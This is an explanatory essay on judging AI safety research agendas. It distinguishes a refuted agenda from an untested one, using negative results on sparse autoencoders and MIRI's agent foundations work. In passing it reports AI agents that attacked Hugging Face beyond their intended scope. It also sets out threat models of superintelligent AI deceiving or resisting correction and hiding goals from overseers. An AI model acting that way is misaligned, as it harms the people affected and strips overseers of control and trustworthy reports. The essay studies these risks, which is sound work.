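# When an untested AI safety agenda is treated as refuted

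## What an AI safety agenda claims, and five verdicts on it

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from doing serious unintended harm. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series by Arb Research, covers technical work meant to prevent such harm from future systems. Much of that work concerns alignment, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. A system that departs from what people intended is misaligned. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes a recent case in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and continued even though one of them had written that the attack was outside the intended scope.

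Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three ideals that go by the name "alignment". Some researchers call a system aligned when it reliably does the task its developers set. Others ask whether its use worsens social problems such as bias or misinformation. The oldest sense, from around 2016, concerns very capable future systems that might pursue goals of their own and escape human control. Two agendas address this last danger. Agent foundations seeks a mathematical theory of agents as groundwork for aligning very capable AI, and non-agentic AI aims to build systems that predict or explain without pursuing goals in the world. Critics have written off both agendas, but that does not establish whether anyone tested their central claims.

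An agenda is a line of safety research with its own account of the danger, a proposed method and a reason to expect the method to help. The borders between agendas are loose. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* says that similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" can unite many papers and organisations into one agenda. The review sorted the field into about 70 agendas.

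### Experiments on current models, theory about future ones

How much evidence researchers can gather about an agenda depends on how they work. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates empirical from conceptual alignment research. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing models. They might build a lie detector that reads a language model's internal activity and count how often it catches a false statement. People will argue over what the count means, but they can usually test their interpretations with further experiments. Conceptual researchers work on definitions, threat models and designs for systems not yet built, and their colleagues can judge the results only by thinking and arguing about them. Carlsmith considers the human record at judging such work fairly weak, and points to persistent disagreements in philosophy and futurism.

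Mathematics complicates the split. Carlsmith notes that people are decent at checking whether a proof is correct, so a theoretical agenda can produce theorems that everyone accepts. People can still disagree about whether a theorem is useful for understanding a real AI system.

The line between the two kinds of work also moves. Carlsmith classes the 2018 proposal for "AI safety via debate" as conceptual research. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can more easily spot the truth. As models improved, researchers could test some of the ideas in that family. The UK's AI Security Institute is trying to speed this up, and its *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for work that turns alignment's conceptual problems into measurable tasks. An agenda can therefore go untested for years only because what it needs to be tested on does not exist yet.

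Empirical work "has come to dominate the field", according to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), but empirical researchers haven't necessarily tested the claims they care about most. Those who worry about takeover have no superhuman system to study, so, as Jha and colleagues point out, they study proxies, such as the apparent preferences of today's language models. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can test an alignment mechanism only before an AI has a real chance to overpower its operators, but the mechanism has to work afterwards. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends the worry to theory, since theorists also base their picture of superintelligence on a world that has never contained one. If that is right, theoretical and empirical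 agendas share the same problem, though theoretical ones have it to a greater degree.

### Three claims inside one agenda

An invented agenda makes the parts easier to see. Five researchers fear that a future AI will hide its real goals from the people overseeing it. They propose to find a mathematical signature of goals, a quantity that an overseer could compute from a network's internal workings and that would expose a concealed goal. They have three years of funding. They are making three claims:

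- The danger is real: capable AI systems will, or well might, conceal their goals.
- The method would reduce the danger: an overseer with the signature in hand would catch systems that otherwise slip through.
- The method can be worked out with the people and time available: a group of roughly this size can find the signature before anyone builds the AI that makes it necessary.

One of these can easily be true while another is false. The signature might exist and work but take a century to find. Or the team might find it quickly and then learn that an AI able to hide a goal can also disguise the signature.

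An agenda usually shares its danger claim with many others. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches agendas to 13 problems from a list that the researcher davidad published in 2023. It lists 29 agendas for the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations, 26 for the problem that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, and none for the possibility that the plans needed to solve alignment will be too complex for humans to check. So if the five researchers' signature turns out not to be real, the danger they had in mind is as large as before, and a danger can be serious even if nobody is working on it. Rejecting the danger claim affects many more agendas. Jha and colleagues quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun calling worries about takeover "ridiculously overblown". Someone who agrees with him can dismiss dozens of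 agendas without looking at their methods.

Each agenda has its own method claim, which the survey lists as a "theory of change" next to its description of the work. In Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), the work is applying lightweight tools for reading a model's internals to concrete safety problems, and the theory of change is that this will quickly yield ways to monitor and control models, for example by detecting hidden goals. The theory of change in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025), on steering a model by manipulating its internal representations while it runs, is much shakier. It includes eight separate assumptions, among them that deception is hard for a model that has had no practice at it. Steering is practical engineering with many experiments, but its case for preventing a catastrophe still depends on these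 assumptions.

The feasibility claim gets the least attention because researchers seldom write it down. It is also the only one of the three claims that depends on how many people work on the agenda.

### Five verdicts

Suppose the three years pass and the team has no usable method. People say the agenda failed. They could mean any of five things.

| Verdict | What it asserts | Claim it concerns |
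|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Someone has shown a central claim false by experiment, proof or sound argument | Danger or method |
| Unpromising | The chance of a payoff is low enough that effort should go elsewhere | Method or feasibility, as an estimate |
| Too slow | The method will not be ready when people need it | Feasibility |
| Abandoned | People stopped working on the agenda, for whatever reason | None |
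| Untested | Nobody has done work that would probably have come out differently if a central claim were false | Whichever claim lacks the test, which stays open |

To call the agenda refuted, a critic needs a result that contradicts something the team claimed. For example, an experimenter might plant hidden goals in a hundred small networks and find that the proposed signature detects them no better than chance. That result counts against the agenda if the team had said the signature would also appear in small networks, but counts for much less if they had made claims only about far more capable ones.

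A proof could also refute an agenda, but that depends heavily on how the agenda's claim is worded. Großmann collects mathematical results on the limits of checking AI systems. One, by Agarwal, concerns whether a system satisfies a given non-trivial alignment property on every possible input. For architectures powerful enough to run any computer program, no procedure can always answer that question. For ordinary feed-forward networks the problem is NP-hard, so in practice the known methods become far too slow on large cases. Großmann concedes that these are worst-case results and that a restricted system or property may be easy to verify. They would refute the claim that a signature works for every conceivable network, but not the claim that it works for the kinds of network companies actually train.

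Calling an agenda "unpromising" takes less evidence than calling it refuted, and it establishes less. Critics usually support this verdict with a track record. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argues from the history of science that hard thinking without new data rarely leads to advances, and that most sciences took off once they had a reliable way of getting data. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues similarly against one group's mathematical-proof approach to alignment, on the grounds that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment and "dumb hacks" and that progress in alignment will probably come that way too. Either argument is a reason to doubt that the five researchers will succeed, but neither is evidence about the signature itself, and both depend on the critic showing that this project resembles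 the ones that failed.

Philosophers of science would call "refuted" a verdict about acceptance and "unpromising" a verdict about pursuit. Fischer, in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, traces the distinction to Larry Laudan, who in 1977 separated the context of acceptance, where scientists choose which theory to treat as true, from the context of pursuit, where they decide what to work on. *Rationally warranted promise*, a more recent paper building on this distinction, treats pursuit in economic terms. A sensible person can decline to pursue an idea that may well be true because it would take too many resources or because there is something better to work on.

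Judging an agenda "too slow" requires estimates of the work remaining and the time left. The team has put in 15 researcher-years. If the whole job takes 100, five people would need another 17 years, which is too slow if powerful AI is likely within ten. Fifty people pursuing the same idea could finish in under two years if the work divided neatly, though research seldom does. The verdict therefore also depends on an assumption about how many people will join, and it can help make itself true by discouraging them from joining.

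The verdict "abandoned" requires only evidence that the work stopped, but even that can be hard for outsiders to find. The Arb reviewers list groups that are active but published nothing that year separately from those they know to be inactive, which they list under "Graveyard". For most of these agendas they asked the people involved whether they had missed anything, and they warn that a paper or researcher's absence from the survey is "not strong negative evidence". If the five researchers have scattered, they may have lost faith in the signature, but they may equally have run out of money or taken better jobs.

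The verdict "untested" requires someone to read what the team did. If they spent three years refining a definition of "goal" and never computed a signature for any network, their output would probably look the same even if the method were hopeless, and the method claim is as open as when they began. If they tried forty candidate signatures on networks with planted goals and all forty failed, they have tested something, even though the one-line summary ("three years, no usable method") is the same.

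An agenda can be unpromising, abandoned and untested at once. Only "refuted" and "untested" exclude each other, when they concern the same claim. In ordinary talk, people blur these verdicts. For example, *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* reports that the theoretical approach "made slow progress and has fallen out of fashion". That describes the approach's speed and popularity, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the theory was wrong.

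### From no result to "wrong"

People in AI safety reach verdicts on an agenda through forum posts, grants, surveys and career choices. According to *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, their community sustains itself partly through web forums and career advising. No journal, academy or agency rules on whether an agenda has failed. Even the more than 100 contributors to the report by Bengio and colleagues, who set priorities in the hope of informing funders, did not declare any agenda a failure.

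In that setting a short argument can settle an agenda's reputation without anyone writing it out. Written out, it runs:

1. The agenda has produced no success.
2. A sound agenda would have produced one by now.
3. Informed funders and researchers passed it over.
4. So the agenda is wrong.

The conclusion is the verdict "refuted". The premises concern output, speed and other people's choices.

Whether premise (1) is true depends on what counts as success. Jha and colleagues give the example of making language models hallucinate less. Someone who wants reliable or socially responsible systems would call that progress, but someone worried about takeover may see a more competent system that is no safer.

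The argument depends mostly on premise (2), which is rarely close to certain. If it were certain, the conclusion would follow from premises (1) and (2) without premise (3). *What Should We Do in Science?*, a university blog post on how to choose research programmes, observes that a new programme cannot have much success before people have developed it. The word "sound" creates a further problem, because an agenda can address a real danger with a method that would work and still have nothing to show after three years if five people were too few. Before inferring from "no success" that the claim about the danger or the method is false, a critic has to rule out that only the feasibility claim was wrong. For a small group working on a hard problem, that is the most likely error.

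Funders reject an agenda they think is too slow as firmly as one they think is false, and the two rejections look alike from outside. Premise (3) therefore offers less independent support than it seems to, because that support depends on assuming that people who know the field would have backed the agenda if it had any merit.

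## Negative results and missing results

An agenda can lack successes because researchers tried the method and it did badly, or because hardly anyone tried it. Only the first is a negative result. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind published a negative result on sparse autoencoders, a popular method for splitting a language model's internal activity into readable parts. That result is a useful comparison for agendas that were never tested.

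### Testing sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each piece of text it processes into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer these models, and they want to identify concepts from the activations. Individual units of the network, called neurons, looked like a bad place to start because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap.

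A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes the activations x, converts them into a much longer list z, and rebuilds an approximate copy x̂ from z. In one common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

The squared term penalises a poor copy, the other term penalises using many entries, and λ sets the balance. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, will represent one concept, and they label it by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot mention the bridge in every response. Some people in AI safety hoped to go much further and produce a complete list of a model's concepts, which an overseer could search for deception.

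Nobody has a true list of a model's concepts to check an SAE against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind looked for an indirect check in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with the ambitious goals, they should already do something that simpler tools can't.

The team tested how well probes could spot harmful intent in users' messages. The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations and learns the weights from labelled examples. The team compared it with a probe that could use only a few SAE latents, sometimes only one. They expected the linear probe to do well on familiar data but to pick up accidental patterns in it. They thought a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts would be less prone to this,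 and so would do better on unfamiliar messages.

They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and held out 3,850 from other datasets. The held-out examples used jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. Some messages only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a nasty instruction in capital letters.

Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful message above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Probes with a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and did well on fresh examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar messages, where the team had expected them to beat the linear probe. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained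 a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations x̂, and it scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data than a probe trained on the original activations. The SAE had apparently discarded information that the task needed.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data. A latent for question marks separated the two training sets very well, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar flaws before running the comparison. They point out that the cleaning also helped the linear probe, which biased the comparison slightly against SAEs.

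Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They cut back on basic SAE research because other teams had reported failures at probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), and because the few successes against good baselines mostly came from niche or contrived settings. They thought SAEs were unlikely to be a game-changer soon and "plausibly never", and suspected that the field had over-invested. They also wrote that SAEs were not useless, that some people should keep working on them, and that it is very hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones.

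The experiment refuted one prediction, that sparse SAE probes would generalise better on this task with these SAEs. The team judged the programme as a whole "unpromising" based on several results together.

### What the failure counted against

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment didn't test the central claims about SAEs. He argued that sparse probes might generalise no better than ordinary ones even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into understandable concepts. He thought the team had instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts.

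His objection concerns the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sparse probes would lose this contest 95% of the time with bad SAEs and 80% of the time with excellent ones. A loss then multiplies the odds that the SAEs are excellent by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, so it is only weak evidence against them. If excellent SAEs would lose only 10% of the time, the same loss multiplies the odds by about 0.11. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the size of the gap mattered. A close second would have satisfied him, but a clear gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He added that he had changed his mind because of all the results together, and that his team disagreed about how much weight this one deserved.

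The team's own possible explanations support some of Marks's caution. Harmful intent may not be made up of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. Or the SAEs may have missed some of the right concepts or learned them poorly, which better training could fix. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and they have very different consequences for the agenda.

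Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tried SAE probes under scarce data, unbalanced classes and noisy labels, conditions that might have favored SAEs, and found no overall advantage. They added that they could not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are useful for a different kind of task. In the failed tasks, they observe, someone names a concept beforehand and asks the SAE to detect or produce it. Simpler methods have an advantage there because an SAE's rebuilt copy of the activations carries less information than the original, and because language models are already trained to follow prompts. The successes come from tasks where nobody knows the concept in advance, such as finding out what makes readers click on a headline.

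Peng and colleagues drew this distinction after the results were in, which is a reason for some suspicion, since an agenda's supporters can nearly always find a task it hasn't failed yet. But the distinction implies a testable prediction that SAEs should beat other methods at discovery. The evidence was mixed. Kantamneni and Engels had found that simple baselines could match SAEs at identifying accidental patterns in data, which is a kind of discovery.

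Other researchers revisited the failures of SAE steering on AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues that measures how well a method can push a given concept into a model's answers. SAEs had done worse on it than asking for the concept in the prompt. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that most of the gap closes when researchers choose latents by their effect on the model's output instead of by the texts that activate them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents with the tags that Stack Exchange users had put on their own posts. SAE steering then came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning reference, though prompting still did better. So part of the original failure came from how researchers chose and labelled latents. This doesn't explain the harmful-intent result, because an algorithm chose those latents without using labels.

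The earlier successes needed the same scrutiny. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built SAEs with important parts fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting values. These SAEs did about as well on the standard measures as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how readable the latents are, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a model's answers. In artificial data where the researchers knew the true features, SAEs of three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, despite accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE would probably have scored well on these measures whether or not it had learned the model's concepts, so a good score was weak evidence that it had.

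In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six measures of sparse autoencoder (SAE) quality and advised researchers to stop using two of them. At some settings, both gave an SAE worse scores the longer it trained. The most reliable of the six used 113 datasets instead of a handful, but even it struggled to distinguish variants of the same design. Researchers are still building and testing SAEs, with more controls than before. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a comparison that used five training runs of each kind of SAE and randomly chosen features as a control.

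Retellings were less careful. In the newsletter edition of *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote that DeepMind was deprioritising "its work on mechanistic interpretability", which would have led readers to think it had given up on the whole field. The DeepMind team had listed the other interpretability projects they were moving to, and called understanding the concepts in a model's activations a crucial problem. The website edition of the article, at AI Frontiers, correctly mentions only sparse autoencoders.

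In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, challenged even the premise behind SAEs by arguing that single neurons are much more readable than people had thought. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in 2023, and now judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work a solid contribution but warns that the old and new percentages don't measure the same thing. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, doubts that explaining much of what a neuron does will give a complete picture. If Cammarata is right, researchers have less need of SAEs, but reading a model's internals looks more achievable than it did when the SAE results came in.

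### Arguments from ignorance

Most disputed agendas have no experiment like DeepMind's. The critic has only the absence of success and infers from it that the method doesn't work. Such an inference is often sensible, although logic textbooks list it as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. For example, someone who looks in the fridge and sees no milk reasonably concludes that there is none.

*A Bayesian Approach to the Argument from Ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) explains why some arguments from ignorance are better than others. The argument that a drug has no side effects because experimenters found none is weak after one experiment and much stronger after fifty. Its strength also depends on whether the experiments would have detected any side effects. By contrast, the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't fails, because nobody has run a search whose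 result would depend on whether ghosts exist.

In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, Sober (2009) argues from likelihoods that failing to find something is evidence against it whenever the failure is more probable if the thing is absent than if it is present. The slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" is therefore wrong as a general rule. It is nearly right in practice when the evidence is very slight, and exactly right when the search had no chance of success, as when a fisherman looks for small fish with a net that lets them through.

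*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), written for doctors who read clinical trials, describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although they had calculated that they needed 1,800. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments worked equally well. The trial was too small to support that conclusion, since its data were compatible with a difference of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

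A critic who argues against a research agenda from its lack of results needs to show that people searched hard enough, and in the right way, that a working method would probably have produced something visible. By the same standard, the lack of a refutation counts in an agenda's favour only if somebody seriously tried to refute it, and failed attempts at refutation may never be published. The DeepMind team released their negative results as informal notes because they didn't think the results suited a paper.

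### Counting researcher-years

A simple model shows how much the size of the search matters. Suppose an agenda's method can work, and that each year of one researcher's effort then has a chance p of producing a visible success. The chance of a year without one is 1 − p, and the chance of n such years, if they are independent, is (1 − p)^n. If the method can't work, suppose for now that no successes appear at all, so the silence is certain. The likelihood ratio is then (1 − p)^n divided by 1, which gives

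odds after = odds before × (1 − p)^n

A reader might start out giving the method a 20% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 4. This figure and those in the rest of this section are illustrative and aren't estimates for any real agenda.

| Chance of success per researcher-year, if the method works | Researcher-years without success | Chance that the method works |
|---|---|---|
| any | 0 | 20% |
| 2% | 5 | 18.4% |
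| 2% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 0.2% | 200 | 14.3% |

Here p is the chance that one researcher-year produces a success if the agenda can work. Five researcher-years without success barely lower the odds that it can. Two hundred lower those odds by about 98% if p is 2%, but by only about a third if p is 0.2%. Halving the odds takes about 34 researcher-years without success at 2% and about 346 at 0.2%.

People outside a field usually know how long it has existed but not how much work went into it, which is what the formula depends on. A group of five takes 40 years to put in 200 researcher-years. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the teams adjusting the behaviour of current models have more than 500 full-time equivalents, who put in that much work in under five months. A ten-year search can therefore be very small or very large.

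Nobody knows p either, and this uncertainty makes missing results weaker evidence against the method than a single best guess would suggest. Suppose the reader thinks 2% and 0.2% are equally likely. After 200 researcher-years without success, the method still has a 7.9% chance of working. Using the average, 1.1%, would give 2.7%. About 97% of the 7.9% comes from the case where p is 0.2%, in which the method works but progress is very slow.

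A defender may explain the lack of results by saying that the problem is very hard. That protects the claim that the method would work, but it weakens the claim that a group of this size can finish in time. Of the five verdicts, "too slow" then replaces "refuted", because at p = 0.2% the average wait for a first success is 500 researcher-years, or a century for five people.

The assumption that a hopeless method produces no successes also favors the critic too much. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong baseline that erased the improvement. If a method that doesn't work yields apparent successes at a rate q per researcher-year, the multiplier becomes ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^n. With p = 2% and q = 1%, 200 researcher-years without a reported success leave a 3.2% probability that the method works,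 instead of 0.4%. An agenda whose researchers announce few false successes should get some credit for that, and in a field where researchers often announce them, another announced success is weaker evidence.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only full successes, but partial progress, such as proving a useful lemma or getting a method to work on a toy problem, is also evidence. Suppose a working method produces a partial result in 10% of researcher-years and a hopeless one in 5%. If a team of five works for a year and only one of them gets a partial result, the odds that the method works are multiplied by (0.10/0.05) × (0.90/0.95)^4, or about 1.6. If we also account for the lack of a full success, and treat the two kinds of result as independent, the chance that the method works rises from 20% to 26.7%.

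Partial results, such as lemmas or attractive examples, support an agenda only if a method that doesn't work would produce fewer of them. Korznikov and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with some parts fixed at random had latents nearly as readable as those of ordinary SAEs, so readable latents are weaker evidence of progress than they seemed. A critic and a defender can agree on every result an agenda has produced and still disagree about how often a method that doesn't work would produce the same results.

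The formula also treats researcher-years as independent attempts, which they seldom are. People who trained together, read the same papers and share the same starting assumptions tend to get stuck on the same problems. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the group's shared approach is the wrong way to carry out a method that could work. If it is wrong, no amount of work on it will succeed. With p = 2% for the right approach, 200 researcher-years without a result then leave an 11.3% chance that the method works, compared with 0.4% if the attempts were independent. Even a million researcher-years would leave it at 11.1%. An observer eventually learns almost nothing new when more people try the same approach, and would learn much more from a few people with different assumptions.

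This objection weakens the critic's case, but it requires that the agenda contain approaches nobody has tried, and someone should be able to say roughly what they are. Otherwise defenders can use "they went about it the wrong way" to excuse any failure.

A critic could object that the formula ignores why n, the number of researcher-years, is small. Researchers may have left because they saw a dead end, and people who have worked closely on a problem often know things they never publish. If they did leave for that reason, a small n is itself a bad sign for the agenda.

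Departures are also evidence, and the same kind of calculation applies to them. Suppose a team would break up 60% of the time if its method were hopeless and 40% of the time if the method were sound, since people also leave for money, family or a project that seems more urgent. A break-up then multiplies the odds that the method works by two-thirds. After five researcher-years without success, it lowers the chance from 18.4% to 13.1%. This is a larger drop than the five researcher-years without success produced, but it is far too small to refute the method. If ten people leave together after one discouraging meeting, their departures are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

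Informed people can leave a field too early, as Cammarata's case shows. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* recounts that he left interpretability "pessimistic" about its future. He later returned to the same sort of evidence and decided that he and much of the field had misread it. His new reading may be wrong, but his earlier departure clearly didn't settle whether interpretability had a future.

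A researcher's departure from an agenda is much more informative when the researcher explains it. The DeepMind team described their task and baseline and explained why they changed direction, so Marks could dispute the inference. An outsider who hears only that "the experts left" has to guess what the experts knew.

### Tests for theorems and for systems nobody has built

All of this assumes that the research could have produced a success or exposed a failure. Researchers can test SAEs by running an experiment and counting mistakes. It is less obvious what would count as a test when an agenda produces mathematics or makes claims about machines that don't exist.

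The five researchers who want a mathematical signature of goals might prove that any network with a certain kind of goal must show the signature. The theorem would test the mathematical part of their method claim, because no correct proof could exist if that part were false. How much the theorem contributes to safety depends on its assumptions. If no real network has a "goal" in the theorem's sense, an overseer would learn nothing from even a flawless proof. A theorem that follows easily from the chosen definitions is an even weaker test, since the team could have proved it whether or not the definitions were any good.

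An impossibility proof can count against the team's claims, but like the worst-case results that Großmann collects, it may refute only a claim about every conceivable network. The team could respond by weakening a requirement, for instance by accepting a signature that catches most hidden goals. That would be a new claim and would leave the old one refuted.

Failing to find a proof is much weaker evidence than proving that none exists. The formula applies to such a failure, with p as the chance that a year of one mathematician's work would produce the proof. For deep problems, p may be tiny.

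The most demanding test of a theory is to use it in a design. Researchers would build an overseer that relies on the signature and compare it with the best overseer that doesn't, on networks where a third party has planted goals. The SAE research shows how much this comparison matters. SAE latents did carry information about harmful intent, and the team could easily have reported that as a success if they had never trained a linear probe. Similarly, a theory might help engineers build something they could have built just as well without it.

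Some theorists claim only that their work will help people think clearly about the problem. A design competition can't test that directly, but one could check whether researchers outside the group use the new concepts, and whether they catch errors with them that they would otherwise have missed. If nobody can name such an error after many researcher-years, that is evidence against the claim, with the strength given by the formula.

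Claims about future systems need a further premise that connects them to something observable now. Smith and colleagues openly stated the premise that if SAEs were ever going to be useful for ambitious goals, they should be useful for something today. Marks holds a similar view of interpretability in general, that even a vague and approximate version should already help. Neither can prove the premise. A tool might become useful only above some threshold of accuracy, in which case early failures would be weak evidence about its later usefulness.

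The premise is more doubtful for an agenda about superhuman systems. If the five researchers make claims only about such systems, neither a success nor a failure on small networks is strong evidence about those claims, so the team can't count the successes and dismiss the failures. They can, however, say beforehand which present-day result would change their minds, and by how much. For example, they might predict that the signature should get stronger as networks grow, and then measure it at several sizes. If it gets weaker, that is some evidence against their claims, even though nobody has yet built the systems they are worried about.

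Sometimes a theory isn't developed enough to predict anything about existing systems. The agenda then remains untested until somebody does the theoretical work. A critic can reasonably call that a weakness and fund other work instead, but he doesn't yet have a result to cite against the theory. A long list of things the theory hasn't produced counts as such a result only if he can also say how much work went into it and what that work should have found.

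## Agent foundations: what was tried and what was concluded

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, took up agent foundations in 2013 and parted with its agent foundations team in 2024. In between, its researchers published an agenda, partly solved one of the agenda's problems, and moved most of their effort to other work. MIRI's leaders also made several pessimistic statements about different MIRI projects, and a reader who assumes they all concern the same project could easily conclude that MIRI had declared agent foundations refuted.

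### The 2014 agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the programme. It argues that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent agent would have reasons to take resources that people use, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to correct it.

Soares and Fallenstein didn't think testing alone could rule this out. In a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, a search algorithm had to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have shown this solution. Soares and Fallenstein expected a superintelligent system to find much stranger ones, so they wanted a formal explanation of why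 a system would behave well outside its tests.

Soares and Fallenstein compared the missing theory to the theory of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board never determines the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to draw the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the end. No computer can build the whole tree, but people who understand the ideal solution can explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to give general intelligence the same kind of foundation. Their central claim about method was that, where mistakes can kill people, certain theoretical insights have to come before the application.

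They thought a full explanation had to define exactly what problem the system should solve and then show why a particular practical system solves it. The second part would have to wait until someone had practical designs for smarter-than-human systems, so from the start the agenda postponed testing the theory against a working machine.

MIRI chose problems that researchers could start on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered for alignment in particular, and that people couldn't safely hand over to AI systems. It published six supporting papers. According to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), it adopted the title "Agent Foundations" only in 2016, to distinguish this agenda from another it planned to pursue in parallel.

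One problem was how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. Ray Solomonoff's classic theory of ideal prediction assumes that the predictor is outside its environment and receives observations through a single channel, but a real machine is part of the world it predicts. Its model of that world may also use different concepts from the ones that define its goals. For example, if its designers want it to make diamonds and define a diamond by an arrangement of atoms, someone has to specify what counts as a diamond in a model built from quantum physics.

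Decision theory posed another problem. Suppose a program has to choose between cooperating with an exact copy of itself and cheating it. Cheating gives the program a better result for any fixed choice by the copy, but both do worse if they both cheat than if they both cooperate. If the program treats the copy's choice as already settled, it will cheat. The copy follows the same rule, so it cheats too, and both do badly. MIRI's researchers looked for a rule that would handle such cases, which arise whenever others can predict an agent by running or analysing its program.

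Another problem was self-trust. An agent that can rewrite its own program has to judge whether the new version will keep the properties that made the old one safe. Abram Demski calls this the "tiling agents" problem in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). The new version may be more intelligent, so the old one can't predict its actions in detail and has to trust it on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals. Demanding a proof doesn't help much. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an agent can't get proof that its successor reasons soundly, even if the successor reasons exactly as it does. Demski is also interested in when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

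### Logical uncertainty, from question to theorem

MIRI's best-documented progress was on logical uncertainty, which is how to reason about mathematical facts that one hasn't had time to work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Most people don't know this digit, and no observation of the world would help them find it. They could calculate it, but until they did, a sensible person would give about a 10% chance that it is a 7.

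Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that answer. One of its laws says that if A implies B, then

P(A) ≤ P(B)

Let φ stand for "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ, because in logic any statement implies a true one. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, its probability must be zero by the same reasoning. Probability theory assumes someone who has already worked out every consequence of what they know.

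The philosopher-statistician I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950. Some later researchers proposed relaxing the law until someone had proved the implication, but this left open what probabilities to assign in the meantime. It wasn't clear what a solution would look like, so people listed properties that a good reasoner should have. For example, it should be possible to program, and its beliefs should become consistent in the long run. About 30% of the statements to which it gives a 30% chance should turn out true.

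Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the list with one condition, which they described in terms of a stock market. Each mathematical statement φ has a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is the price at which anyone can buy or sell that share. A slow process proves theorems one after another, gradually settling what the shares are worth.

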